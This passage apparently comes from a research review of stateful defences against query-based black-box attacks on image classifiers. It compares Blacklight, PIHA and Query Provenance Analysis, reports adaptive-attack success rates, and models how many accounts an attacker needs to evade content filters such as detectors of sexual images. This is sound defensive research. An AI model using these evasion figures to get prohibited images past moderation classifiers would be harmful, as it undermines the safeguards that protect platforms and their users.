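The alarm counts add almost no information about the two attacks beyond their query totals. After each alarm the record is empty, and 50 more queries must arrive before another alarm is possible, so at most one query in 51 can raise one. Dividing the two query totals by 51 gives 6,376 and 289, almost exactly the reported counts, so the defence raised an alarm at practically every opportunity.

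### Blacklight

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, replace the learned distance with a fingerprint that a program can look up directly. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Reduce each pixel value to one of a few coarse levels, 50 apart on the 0–255 scale, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the image as one long row of 3,072 values and take every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 runs.
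3. Convert each run into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, and keep the top 50 in numerical order. A secret value in the calculation stops outsiders from predicting the hashes.
4. Reject the query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of a single stored query from any account.

Moving a pixel value to another level changes at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so nearly identical images have nearly identical fingerprints. Unrelated images share very few hashes. Blacklight's fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes, about three times as much as Stateful Detection's encoding, but Blacklight is faster. Its search time hardly depends on the number of stored queries, whereas Stateful Detection's grows in proportion to that number.

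Li, Shan and colleagues compared the two defences on CIFAR-10. They assumed that the attacker continues the attack from another account after each detection. ECO is a score-based attack that does not estimate gradients.

| Attack | Queries detected, Stateful Detection | Queries detected, Blacklight | Attack success, Stateful Detection | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
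| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

Stateful Detection can detect at most one query in 51 (1.96%), so its low rates mostly reflect the rule that clears the record and don't show that its encoder fails to recognise similar images. Its poor results in the success column depend on assuming that new accounts are free. Chen and colleagues instead assume that each account has a price, and count the accounts an attacker must open. Blacklight is clearly the better choice if accounts are free, but the comparison doesn't show which defence is better if they are expensive.

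Blacklight detected every attack on all four datasets that Li, Shan and colleagues tested, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The result is less impressive on MNIST, where four of the five attacks failed in more than half of their runs even without the defence.

Eykholt and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it causes an error before it triggers an alarm. They ran PGD and Square Attack 100 times each against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Without monitoring, both attacks succeeded every time, PGD after an average of 7 queries and Square Attack after an average of 63. With Blacklight monitoring the queries, PGD succeeded 41 times and Square Attack 24 times. On an adversarially trained network, these successes fell to 7 and 13, because an attack that needs more attempts gives the monitor more queries to compare. The record includes PGD's queries only because the experiment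 ran PGD on the monitored model.

I trust the direction of this result more than the exact numbers. Without monitoring, Square Attack also succeeded in all 100 trials on the adversarially trained network. Yet the same paper reports that this network has 81.32% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 82.60% on clean images. Repeated rounds of the attack may have exceeded the perturbation budget.

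### Catching attacks without flagging ordinary users

A looser threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary queries. When Li, Shan and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15, its false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. Its detection rate rose from 40% to 95% for Boundary Attacks with a large perturbation budget but stayed at 40% for HopSkipJump at the same budget.

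Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive limits on what such defences can achieve. Their simplest model rounds every input value to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result matches an earlier one. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each value. If q is the probability that the noise moves at least one value by more than 0.5, then

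detection rate ≤ 1 − q · (1 − false alarm rate).

For an input with 100 values and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, q is 0.08 at β = 0.15, and the defence can detect at most 92% of these queries. At β = 0.2, q is 0.71, and it can detect at most 29%. Accepting a false alarm rate of 10% would raise this maximum only to 36%.

The formula printed in the paper mistakenly replaces q with the probability that every value moves by more than 0.5. With 100 values, this probability is practically zero, so the limit would be 100%, which is useless. The steps of the proof support the version above.

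A more general theorem covers defences that use distances and a threshold. Its limit rises when ordinary queries differ more from one another, and falls when the attacker's queries do. The false alarm rate affects the limit only through the factor 1/(1 − false alarm rate), which is 1.001 at a rate of 0.1% and 1.010 at 1%. Reducing false alarms therefore barely changes the limit at rates a service could tolerate.

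The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Hooda and colleagues tested the fingerprints of Blacklight and of PIHA, a similar defence, on up to a million images, and higher detection always came with more false alarms. They also found that gradients estimated from more widely spread queries raised the loss less, which is a disadvantage for the attacker.

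False alarms depend at least as much on the traffic as on the threshold. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and got no false matches. But *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that Stateful Detection and Blacklight may flag a harmless series of similar images, such as stills from a security camera.

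### Relations among many queries

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, measured this problem on frames from 100 videos of faces. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of the frames and PIHA 23.66%. Their own defence, Query Provenance Analysis, flagged 0.23%. It judges groups of related queries instead of looking for one close match:

1. Link each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is too low to matter.
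2. Add up the similarities of all the links in each connected group.
3. Pick out groups whose total is unusually high.
4. If such a group has more than 15 queries, let a neural network decide from the pattern of links whether it looks like an attack.

Suppose 40 queries form one group, joined by 39 links that each have a similarity of 0.3. Blacklight would accept all 40 queries, because none shares more than half its hashes with another. But the group's similarities add up to 39 × 0.3 = 11.7, while two ordinary photographs with a similarity of 0.6 total only 0.6. In tests with HopSkipJump, removing the network in the last step raised the false alarm rate from zero to an average of 5.29%.

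The table shows the share of queries that each defence detected on ImageNet. SurFree is another label-only attack. Without a defence, all four attacks succeed on 100% of images.

| Attack | Average queries | Blacklight | PIHA | Query Provenance Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 346 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| SurFree | 645 | 5% | 6% | 99% |
| Boundary Attack | 6,468 | 3% | 35% | 99% |
| HopSkipJump | 13,237 | 95% | 95% | 98% |

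Neither the success rate nor the number of queries predicts how many queries Blacklight will detect. The detection rate can vary widely even for the same attack. Blacklight detected 3% of the Boundary Attack's ImageNet queries here, but 94.9% in tests by Li, Shan and colleagues. They used the targeted version, which starts from a photograph of the target class. The untargeted version can start from random noise, which may disturb the fingerprints more.

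A defence with a low detection rate can still protect well. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that Blacklight and PIHA still stopped all of these attacks, presumably because the attacks depended on the few queries that were rejected.

Query Provenance Analysis needs about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with about 5 for the other two. On CIFAR-10, some attacks succeed within ten queries on the easiest images, which is too few for Query Provenance Analysis to detect them.

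In tests where attackers sent 1% of all queries, the new defence on average detected 96% of attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.04% of ordinary ones. At these rates, about 96% of flagged queries are attacks. If attackers sent only one query in 10,000, that share would drop to 19%, and most rejected queries would come from ordinary users.

Attacks adapted to such defences have weakened some of them. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, average success rates were 77.63% against Blacklight, 87.72% against PIHA and 4.08% against the team's own defence, Query Provenance Analysis. The last figure may be too low, because the adaptation they tested predates that defence.

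Attacks without such adaptation are still easy to detect. In tests from January 2026, Liu and colleagues found that Blacklight detected one rival attack in 95% of cases and the others in 100%. The 2026 paper on soft labels also describes a defence that uses the margin instead of similarity. It flags a series of queries if the two leading classes repeatedly have almost equal probabilities, which happens when an attack searches along the decision boundary.

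### Flagged queries

Many classifiers filter out malware or forbidden images, and for these the label itself is evidence. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the classifier labels it as bad. A user can upload many harmless pictures without consequences, but a few forbidden ones can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore give the cost of an attack as

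cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × additional cost.

They measured both counts on ImageNet, treating each image's original class as the bad one. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 or, for RayS, an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255.

| Attack | Flagged queries | All queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | 4,975 | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 4,555 | 84% |
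| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 | 54% |
| RayS | 244 | 328 | 74% |

At least half of every attack's queries are flagged, and the total number of queries doesn't show how many. For example, the Boundary Attack sends less than half as many queries as Opt, but only 23% fewer flagged ones.

Total queries and flagged queries can also rank attacks differently. Debenedetti and colleagues tested RayS, and a version of it designed to send fewer flagged queries, on a commercial detector of sexual images. To reach the same median distance, RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the other version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta does, the attacker needs about 25 accounts with RayS and 12 with the other version.

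*Rewriting the Budget*, from 2025, sets the cost of an ordinary query to 1 and that of a flagged query to c*:

total cost = flagged queries × c* + other queries.

Take two attacks that both succeed on 90% of inputs with 1,000 queries per input. Attack A has 800 flagged queries and attack B has 200.

| c* | Cost of A | Cost of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8,200 | 2,800 | 2.9 |
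| 100 | 80,200 | 20,800 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 800,200 | 200,800 | 4.0 |

These attacks are equal by the usual measures, but A costs almost four times as much when flagged queries are expensive. In the test on the commercial detector, RayS costs less than the other version when c* is below about 1.9 and more when c* is above that.

Most earlier attacks treat all queries alike, which corresponds to c* = 1. Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks mostly count only flagged queries, as if c* were infinite. *Rewriting the Budget* shows why counting only flagged queries can also mislead. One of Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks sends about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. The social network X allows 2,400 posts a day and, on the paper's assumption, suspends an account after about ten violations. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but the ordinary ones would use up about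 400 if the attacker opened a new account at each daily limit.

These limits imply a c* of about 240, since one violation uses 1/10 of an account and one ordinary post uses 1/2,400. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 for Facebook and X. Neither estimate comes from a platform's internal data, so it is safer to publish both query counts and let readers apply their own ratio.

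Counting violations can also catch attacks that a search for similar images misses. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests, Blacklight, which uses such a search, detected only 3% of the Boundary Attack's ImageNet queries, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that 84% of that attack's queries were flagged. If a content filter flagged a similar share, a limit of seven violations would stop an account after eight or nine queries on average. Counting violations works only if the classifier has a class that ordinary users rarely trigger. A service that names animals or plants has no such class, so it must rely on similarity.
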